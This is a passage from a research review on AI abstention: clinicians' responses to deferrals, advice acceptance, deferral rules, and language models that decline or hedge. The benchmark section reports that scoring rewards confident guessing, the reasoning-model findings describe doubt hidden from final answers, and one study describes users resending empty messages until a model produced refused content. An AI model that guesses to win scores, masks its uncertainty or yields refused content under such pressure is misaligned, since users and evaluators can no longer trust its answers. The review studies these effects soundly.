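In the wildlife task, the AI had one prediction to show or hide. Jabbour and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which the AI shows some of its predictions about a patient and withholds the others. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of these. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and clinicians decided which conditions to diagnose and treat.

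The 259 clinicians, from nine US states, each judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see every AI score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of certain scores. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. A real system wouldn't know the diagnoses, but using them let the researchers study how clinicians respond to deferral separately from how well a system chooses what to withhold.

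The table covers only the conditions with scores selected for withholding. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
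| Conditions missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed (false positives) | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Inaccurate scores clearly misled clinicians. Treatment accuracy was 62% without AI, 50% when clinicians saw the scores, and 55% when the AI withheld them. The 55% was not significantly lower than the 62%, but the researchers report no test of the difference between 50% and 55%, so the evidence that withholding improved treatment is weaker than the five-point gain suggests. Diagnostic accuracy, which they had chosen in advance as their main outcome, returned almost to its level without AI when the AI withheld the scores.

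The best evidence that abstention isn't neutral is that clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments after the AI deferred, compared with 31% without AI. This rise matters because missing a treatment for this condition may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. If it does three times as much, then across 100 cases that need treatment and 100 that don't, clinicians' errors without AI would do 3 × 31 + 40 = 133 units of harm. A simulation that treats abstention as neutral would use the same total for deferred cases, but the measured rates give 3 × 42 + 41 = 167. Showing clinicians the inaccurate scores would raise the total to 178.

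Withholding could still improve overall accuracy, because clinicians also benefit from the scores they do see. The researchers chose 28 of the AI's 135 scores to withhold. On the conditions with the other 107, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who had some scores withheld. Weighting the results by the number of scores gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective withholding. A real system would probably gain less, since it would withhold more correct scores and show more wrong ones.

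### Whether clinicians took a deferral as an all-clear

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. If so, they would have diagnosed and treated deferred conditions less often whether or not the patient had them, missing more real cases but raising fewer false alarms.

The diagnoses fit this explanation. After a deferral, clinicians' miss rate was 7 percentage points higher than without AI, and their false positive rate was 7 points lower. The response criterion, c, is higher when clinicians are less willing to diagnose a condition. Calculated from the average rates, it was 0.15 without AI and 0.35 after a deferral. The clinicians' ability to tell patients with a condition from those without it hardly changed.

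The treatment decisions fit less well. After a deferral, misses rose by 11 points, but false positives barely changed, going from 40% to 41%. If clinicians had only become less willing to treat, false positives should have dropped to about 29%. Instead, clinicians seem to have become worse at choosing whom to treat. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from 19% to 68%, so neither pattern is firm evidence.

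The researchers also tried to prevent this misreading. Before seeing a deferral, clinicians had to correctly select the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. One of the wrong options was that the tool did not believe the patient had the condition. Clinicians could also look back at the instructions later. This makes a misunderstanding less likely, though a clinician who knows what a deferral means could still find the missing score reassuring.

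A second possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia. This could not have happened in the wildlife task, which had only one question. For conditions with accurate scores, clinicians who saw deferrals gave unneeded treatment no more often (16%) than those who saw every score (17%). They might have done so more often if the visible scores had made those conditions seem more likely. But only 41 of the 107 accurate scores belonged to patients who also had a withheld score, so this comparison could easily miss an effect.

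The order of the cases may also have contributed. The three cases without AI always came first, so clinicians who grew tired or hurried would have done worse on the later ones. Misses rose by about 10 points in both groups, which is consistent with a shared cause, although misleading scores could explain the rise in the group that saw them. On conditions with accurate scores, misses did not rise in either group, but those scores may have helped enough to hide the effect of tiredness. A third group that judged all nine cases without AI would have been a better baseline.

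Finally, deferrals may have made clinicians hesitate. They rated cases as slightly more difficult with deferrals (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17). The wildlife participants may also have inferred that deferred images were difficult, yet they became more accurate. However, they had to rate every photograph for whether it contained an animal, while a clinician who was unsure about a drug could leave it unselected.

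The all-clear explanation is plausible, particularly for the diagnoses, but the experiment can't establish it. Researchers could test it more directly by asking clinicians to guess the withheld score. If clinicians usually guessed "unlikely", they would be treating the deferral as evidence against the condition. Researchers could also test for availability bias by hiding the other scores until clinicians had judged the deferred condition.

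### Advice after an abstention

An abstention can also change how people respond to the AI on later cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people answered eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Each problem had two good answers and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

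The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that always gave advice or one that sometimes abstained. The second AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen problems from problems three to six. On the last two problems, both AIs always recommended a good answer that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
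|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The researchers classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as experts. Abstention affected experts and non-experts differently (p = .016), but the 5-point drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. People's measured accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so confidence in their own skill seems to have mattered more than skill.

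Among the experts, abstention mostly prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. For those who experienced abstentions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Experts reported less of this burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. They also measured burden after the decisions, so they can't show that burden caused those decisions.

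On two of the middle problems, the control group's AI, which always gave advice, recommended the other good answer even to people who had already chosen a good one. Over the first six problems, it disagreed with participants about three times on average, compared with once for the AI that abstained. The experts may therefore have tired of unnecessary disagreement rather than of advice itself. Among experts in the control group, those who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice, but there were only 55 of them.

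Jabbour and colleagues measured how clinicians responded to abstention itself, because the clinicians saw the deferral before they decided about that condition. In the finance experiment, people saw "No advice available" after they had made their first judgement, and the main outcome came from later problems on which the AI did give advice. The experiment therefore measures how readily people accept advice after they have experienced abstention, and doesn't test whether they judge an abstained case as they would without AI. The same confident doctor might miss more conditions when the AI defers and also become more willing to accept its advice on the next patient.

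### How a deferral rule can pass the wrong cases

If people respond differently once the AI defers, a deferral rule based on their unaided accuracy can do worse than the model alone. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases and its doctors have time for 500. Half the cases raise a single question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, and the other half involve several possible conditions. Suppose also that a deferral makes doctors concentrate harder on the single-question cases but miss conditions in the others.

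| Type of case | Model right | Doctor right without AI | Doctor right after a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Several conditions | 80% | 90% | 76% |

A rule based on the doctors' unaided accuracy passes them the cases with several conditions, where they seem to beat the model by 10 percentage points. The expected total is 850 correct decisions, 450 from the doctors and 400 from the model. But the doctors get only 380 right, which brings the total to 780, fewer than the 800 the model would have got right alone.

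The hospital should pass the single-question cases instead, for a total of 840. A simulation based on unaided decisions would predict only 820 for that choice, leading the hospital to reject it. More records of unaided decisions would not correct the mistake, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Deferral can also change what people expect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that the less common answer (the minority class) was over-represented among deferred cases at every level of coverage. A fraud analyst who sees mainly deferred payments may therefore come to expect fraud more often than one who sees a random mix. That expectation could be correct for the current queue but wrong after engineers change the deferral rule. However, *Too Much of the Same* also cites a 2023 study in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on deferred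 items than on randomly chosen ones.

### Wording, training and models of human response

The simplest remedy is to change the message. Bondi and colleagues' results support telling people that the AI deferred, but not showing them its prediction when that prediction is little better than chance. However, their study only compared a notice with no notice. For the clinical system, a more explicit message might read: "No estimate for pneumonia. This is not evidence against pneumonia." None of the three experiments tested such a message. The clinicians had already confirmed much the same point before they started, so repeating it beside the missing score may help only a little.

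Designers also need to decide what reason to give for the abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues refined their instructions with 360 people before the main experiment. In the final version, they explained that the AI abstained deliberately and gave advice only when it would be highly valuable. Acceptance still tended to fall among people who did not consider themselves experts, so the researchers conclude that clear communication isn't enough for everyone. But they tested only one explanation. Telling people that the AI was too uncertain to advise might produce a different response. In a hospital, it would also be safer than implying that the clinician doesn't need help.

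Wolczynski and colleagues suggest using a system that can abstain for confident people and one that always gives advice for those who want more guidance. Constant advice is risky. All the advice in their experiment was correct, so people lost nothing by accepting it often. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, inaccurate scores reduced treatment accuracy by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less medical training, and by 10 among physicians. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people who want the most guidance may also lose the most accuracy when the advice is wrong.

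Training may help, but there is little direct evidence that it does. After deferrals, missed treatments were 13 percentage points above the no-AI rate among clinicians who had never used decision-support tools in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference because the study was too small for reliable subgroup comparisons. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, so something other than experience with AI may explain it. A proper test would randomly assign some clinicians to practise on deferred cases and learn the correct diagnoses afterwards. Those cases would need to include patients who have the deferred condition, so that clinicians learn that a missing score does not rule out the condition.

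Engineers could also account for how people respond to deferral in the rule that decides when the AI defers. The most direct way is to randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same cases, telling one group that the AI has deferred and having the other work without AI. The rule would then use the first group's accuracy. In the invented hospital, about 110 independent decisions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 76%. Detecting a smaller drop would take many more decisions.

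Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, propose a more general version. Their system chooses whether to consult a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the model's. It learns from records of how people responded to different presentations, then estimates the cost of each option:

Cost of keeping a case = expected loss from the model's answer

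Cost of passing a case = expected loss from the combined answer after this message + cost of the person's time

If the system learned that a deferral notice made doctors miss pneumonia, it could show a different message or decide the case itself. It can also adjust when a doctor's time becomes more expensive, without retraining the whole model. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives it was compared with in tests using a simulator fitted to real interaction data, recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, and house-price prediction.

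These tests don't show how people would respond to the system in daily use. The method also needs records that cover the messages it may choose, so it can't reliably evaluate wording that nobody has seen. And people's responses can change. Within about 15 minutes, the self-rated experts in the finance experiment became less willing to accept constant advice, so a hospital would have to keep measuring how its doctors respond to deferrals after the system is in use.

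## Language models that decline to answer

When a fraud or medical system defers, it passes the case to someone trained to judge it. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so if it replies "I don't know", they can look elsewhere, ask again or give up.

### "I don't know" as a flag

The alarm terms apply to a language model if the hazard is that its answer would be wrong. "I don't know" then counts as a flag, and an answer without a warning counts as silence. A false alarm occurs when the model declines to answer a question it would have answered correctly. A miss is a wrong answer given without warning, which researchers call a hallucination if it sounds plausible.

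A user complies with a flag, here the model's abstention, by looking for the answer elsewhere, and relies on silence by using a plain answer without checking it. Compliance can increase searching only slightly, because most people with a question would have looked it up if they had no chatbot. If 95% of them would have, an abstention can raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points. It could even lower it if people take "I don't know" to mean that nobody knows. Reliance can have a much larger effect on searching, because a plain answer can replace the whole search.

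### Different reasons for declining

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, because the question has no definite answer, or because a safety rule requires it to. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second reason with a dog owner who says a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

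| Reason for declining | Would the model's answer be wrong? | What would help the user |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Probably | Another source |
| A question with no definite answer | Yes, if the answer is definite | Adding the missing detail or correcting the question |
| A safety rule | Not necessarily | Depends on why they asked |

A safety refusal flags a different hazard, the harm an answer could do. The model may be able to answer correctly. A user who thinks it can't may conclude that the information is obscure. Mistaking an inability to answer for a safety refusal could be worse, because the user may reword the question until the model produces a guess.

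Models don't always make clear why they decline. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming chats and found phrases such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to" in 138 of them (31%). The reasons the assistants gave were not always correct. The sample over-represents chats with refusals, so 31% is not an estimate for programming chats in general. No study seems to have directly tested whether users can tell the different kinds of refusal apart.

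### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

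Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could still score it below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

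A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

Expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Setting k to t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t.

| Minimum confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (k) |
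|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + k points less. Abstaining therefore loses 1/(1 + k) as many points as a wrong answer, which gives the same threshold.

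Kalai and colleagues recommend adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other benchmarks. They also want each question's instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise a model can't tell how cautious to be, and whether a cautious model outscores others will depend on the hidden penalty.

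The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing by actual models comes from benchmark scores. That depends on how far developers train and select models to do well on benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The last stage rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, and it made the model less likely to abstain from questions it should have declined.

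### Two OpenAI models compared

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a September article about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |
| Share of given answers that were right | 46% | 24% |

The last row shows right answers as a share of all answers given, which is 22/48 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24/99 for o4-mini. In alarm terms, this is the negative predictive value (NPV). An answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini was nearly twice as likely to be right as one from o4-mini, although o4-mini had the higher accuracy score.

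o4-mini scores higher when wrong answers lose no points, but gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. The published comparison doesn't show how either model would respond to instructions that stated the penalty.

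The PPV of the abstentions, which is the share that replaced a wrong answer, can't be calculated from these figures. Nobody knows how gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered the 52% of questions it declined. The table shows three possibilities.

| Declined questions it would have got right | PPV of abstentions | Share of all would-be errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 52 | 96% | 66% |
| 13 of 52 | 75% | 60% |
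| 24 of 52 | 54% | 52% |

In the last row, the model would have been right about as often on the questions it declined as on those it answered, so abstaining at random would have worked about as well. The high abstention rate is equally consistent with all three rows.

To find the PPV, researchers have to make the model answer the declined questions too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this by having the model answer every question first. The model then sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to commit to the answer or abstain, so researchers can also grade the answers it chose not to commit to.

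In such a test, a model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions will be right a quarter of the time, so even perfectly justified abstentions would have a PPV of only about 75%. A model may also abstain at a different rate once its own answer is in its context, so the PPV may differ in ordinary use.

### How developers make models abstain

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one describing the situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. It increased appropriate abstentions without adding many needless ones, though the researchers doubt it improves a model's underlying ability to reason about uncertainty.

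Developers can also train a model with rewards that make abstaining worthwhile. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and states the scores in the prompt.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and answer only if the replies agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Checking for agreement would have caught those guesses, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats. The same model replied "2" or "3" in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A rule that required five matching replies out of ten would have accepted a wrong answer.

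### What the benchmarks have found

AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others lack a necessary detail, in some cases because the researchers deleted the background information from mathematics and science problems. Because a definite answer to any of these questions is inappropriate by design, the researchers could count errors without making the model answer every question.

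The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing information. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than the smallest. The scores depend on a broad definition of abstention that includes caveats and partial answers. They also depend on the judgments of a language model, which agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

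Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained appropriately 24% less often on average. Doubt often appeared in their intermediate steps but not in their final answers. *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, a May 2026 study of instructions to robots, found a similar pattern in the newer GPT 5.4 family, which abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

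Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Those questions all had answers, so a model only had to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model can detect a fault in the question, which may be a different skill.

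Several 2026 benchmarks suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they abstain but are often poor at choosing when to do so. In October, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The table shows how often the models abstained when the correct answer was among the options.

| Model | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
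| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models. Suppose half the questions lack a right option, and a model abstains on 45% of those and 40% of the rest. The right option is then missing from 53% of the questions it abstains on, compared with 50% of all questions. Some abstentions on the original questions may still have been sensible, because the model may not have known the answer.

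*When Confidence Fails* (August 2026) removed the correct option from clinical questions and let models choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o chose it most often, but in only 38% of cases. GPT-5 picked a wrong option in 81% of cases. It was much less cautious here than gpt-5-thinking-mini was on SimpleQA, although the model version and the task were both different.

A model can also catch more would-be errors just by abstaining more often. *PhantomBench* (June 2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3 invented an answer 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%. But the models that abstained most on nonexistent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which is the same trade-off as lowering an alarm's threshold.

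*KGHaluBench* (February 2026) reports more encouraging results. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. If the two models knew about the same amount, Llama's additional abstentions seem to have replaced errors without reducing its right answers. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, which would make them much less useful for this kind of query.

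### Whether people give up or ask again

The best evidence on what people do after a refusal comes from chat logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which a model refused a request with conversations in which it answered an almost identical one, to measure how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message.

The study covered 15 models, some with more than one group of users, and gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A user who leaves may have given up, found another source or decided that the question didn't matter, and the logs don't record the reason.

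In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. These users also often sent an empty message, which made the model generate a new reply that frequently contained the content it had refused to produce.

These were mostly refusals of risky requests, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. People may respond differently when a chatbot doesn't know the answer to an ordinary question. But if they do ask again, they may get an answer despite the earlier abstention. A model that abstains on a question 60% of the time, independently on each try, has a 78% chance of answering at least once in three tries. The eventual answer looks like any other, though the earlier abstentions are still a reason to doubt it.

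Pressing a model doesn't always produce an answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user's insistence on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 points in Qwen3.5 when the evidence was neutral. The user asked the models to confirm the claim, so the models may have abstained because they couldn't confirm it rather than because of the pressure. A confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered abstention by 32 points in Gemma. A model may therefore be less likely to express doubt after a user has coaxed a guess out of it.

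### Whether abstentions make other answers more credible

People might assume that a chatbot willing to say "I don't know" is fairly sure of the answers it does give. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people, who each rated 18 prepared responses to factual questions. Some saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four, with or without a reason. The reason was that the AI had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

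Participants did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused. They had no good reason to, because the refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half the remaining answers were false in every group (an NPV of 50%). The experiment didn't test how people respond when refusals remove mostly wrong answers, or whether they would learn to trust such a system over time.

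Wolczynski and colleagues tested a financial adviser that selectively withheld advice. People who rated themselves as experts became more willing to accept its later advice, perhaps because the researchers had presented its silence as deliberate.

Nahar and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Satisfaction with refusals that gave no reason averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. Which reason people saw made no difference.

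These preferences are a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal because developers also use people's ratings to train and compare models. Ratings like these would reward a plausible guess over an abstention even if every benchmark penalised wrong answers. Votes may have a similar effect. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot responses, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's chance of winning from 36% to 8%.

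None of these studies measured whether people check more after an abstention or move to another source. To test this, researchers could give people factual questions, a search engine and a payment for each right answer. One group would have no chatbot, another would have one that always answers, and a third would have one that abstains on questions it would probably get wrong. Researchers could then use search logs to compare how often people looked elsewhere after an abstention, after an answer and with no chatbot at all. If people with the abstaining chatbot checked its answers less often than people whose chatbot always answered, the abstentions would have increased their reliance on the answers it did give.

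## Language models that attach uncertainty warnings

A language model can answer a question and warn that the answer may be wrong, instead of declining to answer. The user then has an answer to work with but has to decide how much of it to check. These warnings take four forms.

| Form | Example | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | A line under the chat box stating that AI can make mistakes | Every answer |
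| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems…" | One answer |
| Numerical confidence | "70% confident" | One answer or one claim |
| Highlight | A red background | Particular words, numbers or claims |

In a language model's output, an uncertainty warning is the flag and unmarked text is the silence. Users comply with a warning by doubting or checking the text it marks, and rely on silence by checking unmarked text less.

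### Warnings that appear on every answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that warnings about mistakes appear throughout the major chatbot platforms, yet users often accept wrong answers uncritically. A standing disclaimer may remind a new user that chatbots make mistakes. But like a fraud warning on every payment, it can't help anyone choose what to check.

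Users can learn more from warnings that appear on only some answers. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. The table shows the most a user could learn from the warnings if the developer placed them on wrong answers first.

| Answers with a warning | Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 19.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
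| 97% | 20.6% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | – |

A very rare warning can be strong evidence, but its absence means almost nothing. If nearly every answer carries a warning, only its absence can be informative.

### Twenty claims and five highlights

Highlights can distinguish between claims within one answer. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, 4 of them wrong, and the system highlights 5.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
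|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unmarked | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The highlights have a PPV of 60%, meaning that 60% of the highlighted claims are wrong. One of the 15 unmarked claims is wrong, so the NPV is 93%. A highlighted claim is therefore nine times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one.

A hypothetical reader recognises every error she checks. Without highlights, she checks 8 of the 20 claims at random and finds 1.6 errors on average. With highlights, she checks 90% of the highlighted claims and 10% of the others, so her compliance is 50 percentage points and her reliance is 30. She now makes 6 checks instead of 8 and finds 2.8 errors on average, but her chance of catching the unmarked error falls from 40% to 10%.

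If the system highlighted five claims at random, the same habits would lead her to find fewer errors than she would with no highlights. On average, one highlighted claim and three unmarked ones would be wrong, and she would find only 1.2 of those four errors.

An NPV of 93% per claim may also be too low for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. If each of the 15 unmarked claims independently had a 1-in-15 chance of being wrong, about 64% of such answers would contain at least one unmarked error.

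### Hedges in medical search

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to verbal hedges. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong.

One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly.

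| What people saw | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |

The second column shows how often people rejected a wrong answer. First-person hedges raised this rate by 19 percentage points and impersonal hedges by 15, compared with the AI that never hedged. This is compliance in Meyer's sense. These breakdowns were exploratory and come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

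In their main analysis, Kim and colleagues found that only first-person hedges had a significant effect overall. People who saw these hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and answered more questions correctly (72.8% against 63.9%). The researchers conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters.

However, impersonal hedges seem to have worked better as flags. People in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, and those who saw them were also less willing to use it in future. General wariness helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time and its hedges were placed at random. With a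 mostly accurate AI and well-placed hedges, people would do better to doubt only the hedged answers.

This study also measured how often people rejected wrong answers that had no hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges on other answers rejected these about as often as people who saw no hedges at all (32.8% against 33.0%), and people who saw first-person hedges rejected them more often. There was therefore no sign that hedges on some answers made people trust the others more. Pennycook and colleagues did find a similar effect with headlines, the implied truth effect, where warnings on some made others seem more accurate.

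Plain AI answers replaced much of people's own searching. People reported using their own internet searches for 92.9% of answers without AI, compared with 19.1% when the AI gave plain answers, partly because they could use the links in the AI's answers instead. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported searching more often after a hedged answer (34.1%) than after an unhedged one (23.0%).

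How people explain a hedge could affect whether they check the answer. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following rules about medical advice. Someone who sees a hedge as legal cover has less reason to check that particular answer.

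### Confidence that readers infer and confidence they can see

Readers of ordinary chatbot prose are poor at telling which answers to doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. It used expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If somebody is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

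The error was much larger for people than for the models on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that the standard explanations did not convey.

Showing users a numerical confidence score doesn't necessarily solve this, because the score can be wrong too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who sees "90%" has to work out what it means in practice.

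In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied whether people can learn to do this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. Each person completed 50 trials with one of four versions, and the AI was right half the time in every version.

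| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher meant less accurate | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to believe it only when its confidence score was above about 75%. People accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of people were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

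Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance a person gives it of being right, then:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

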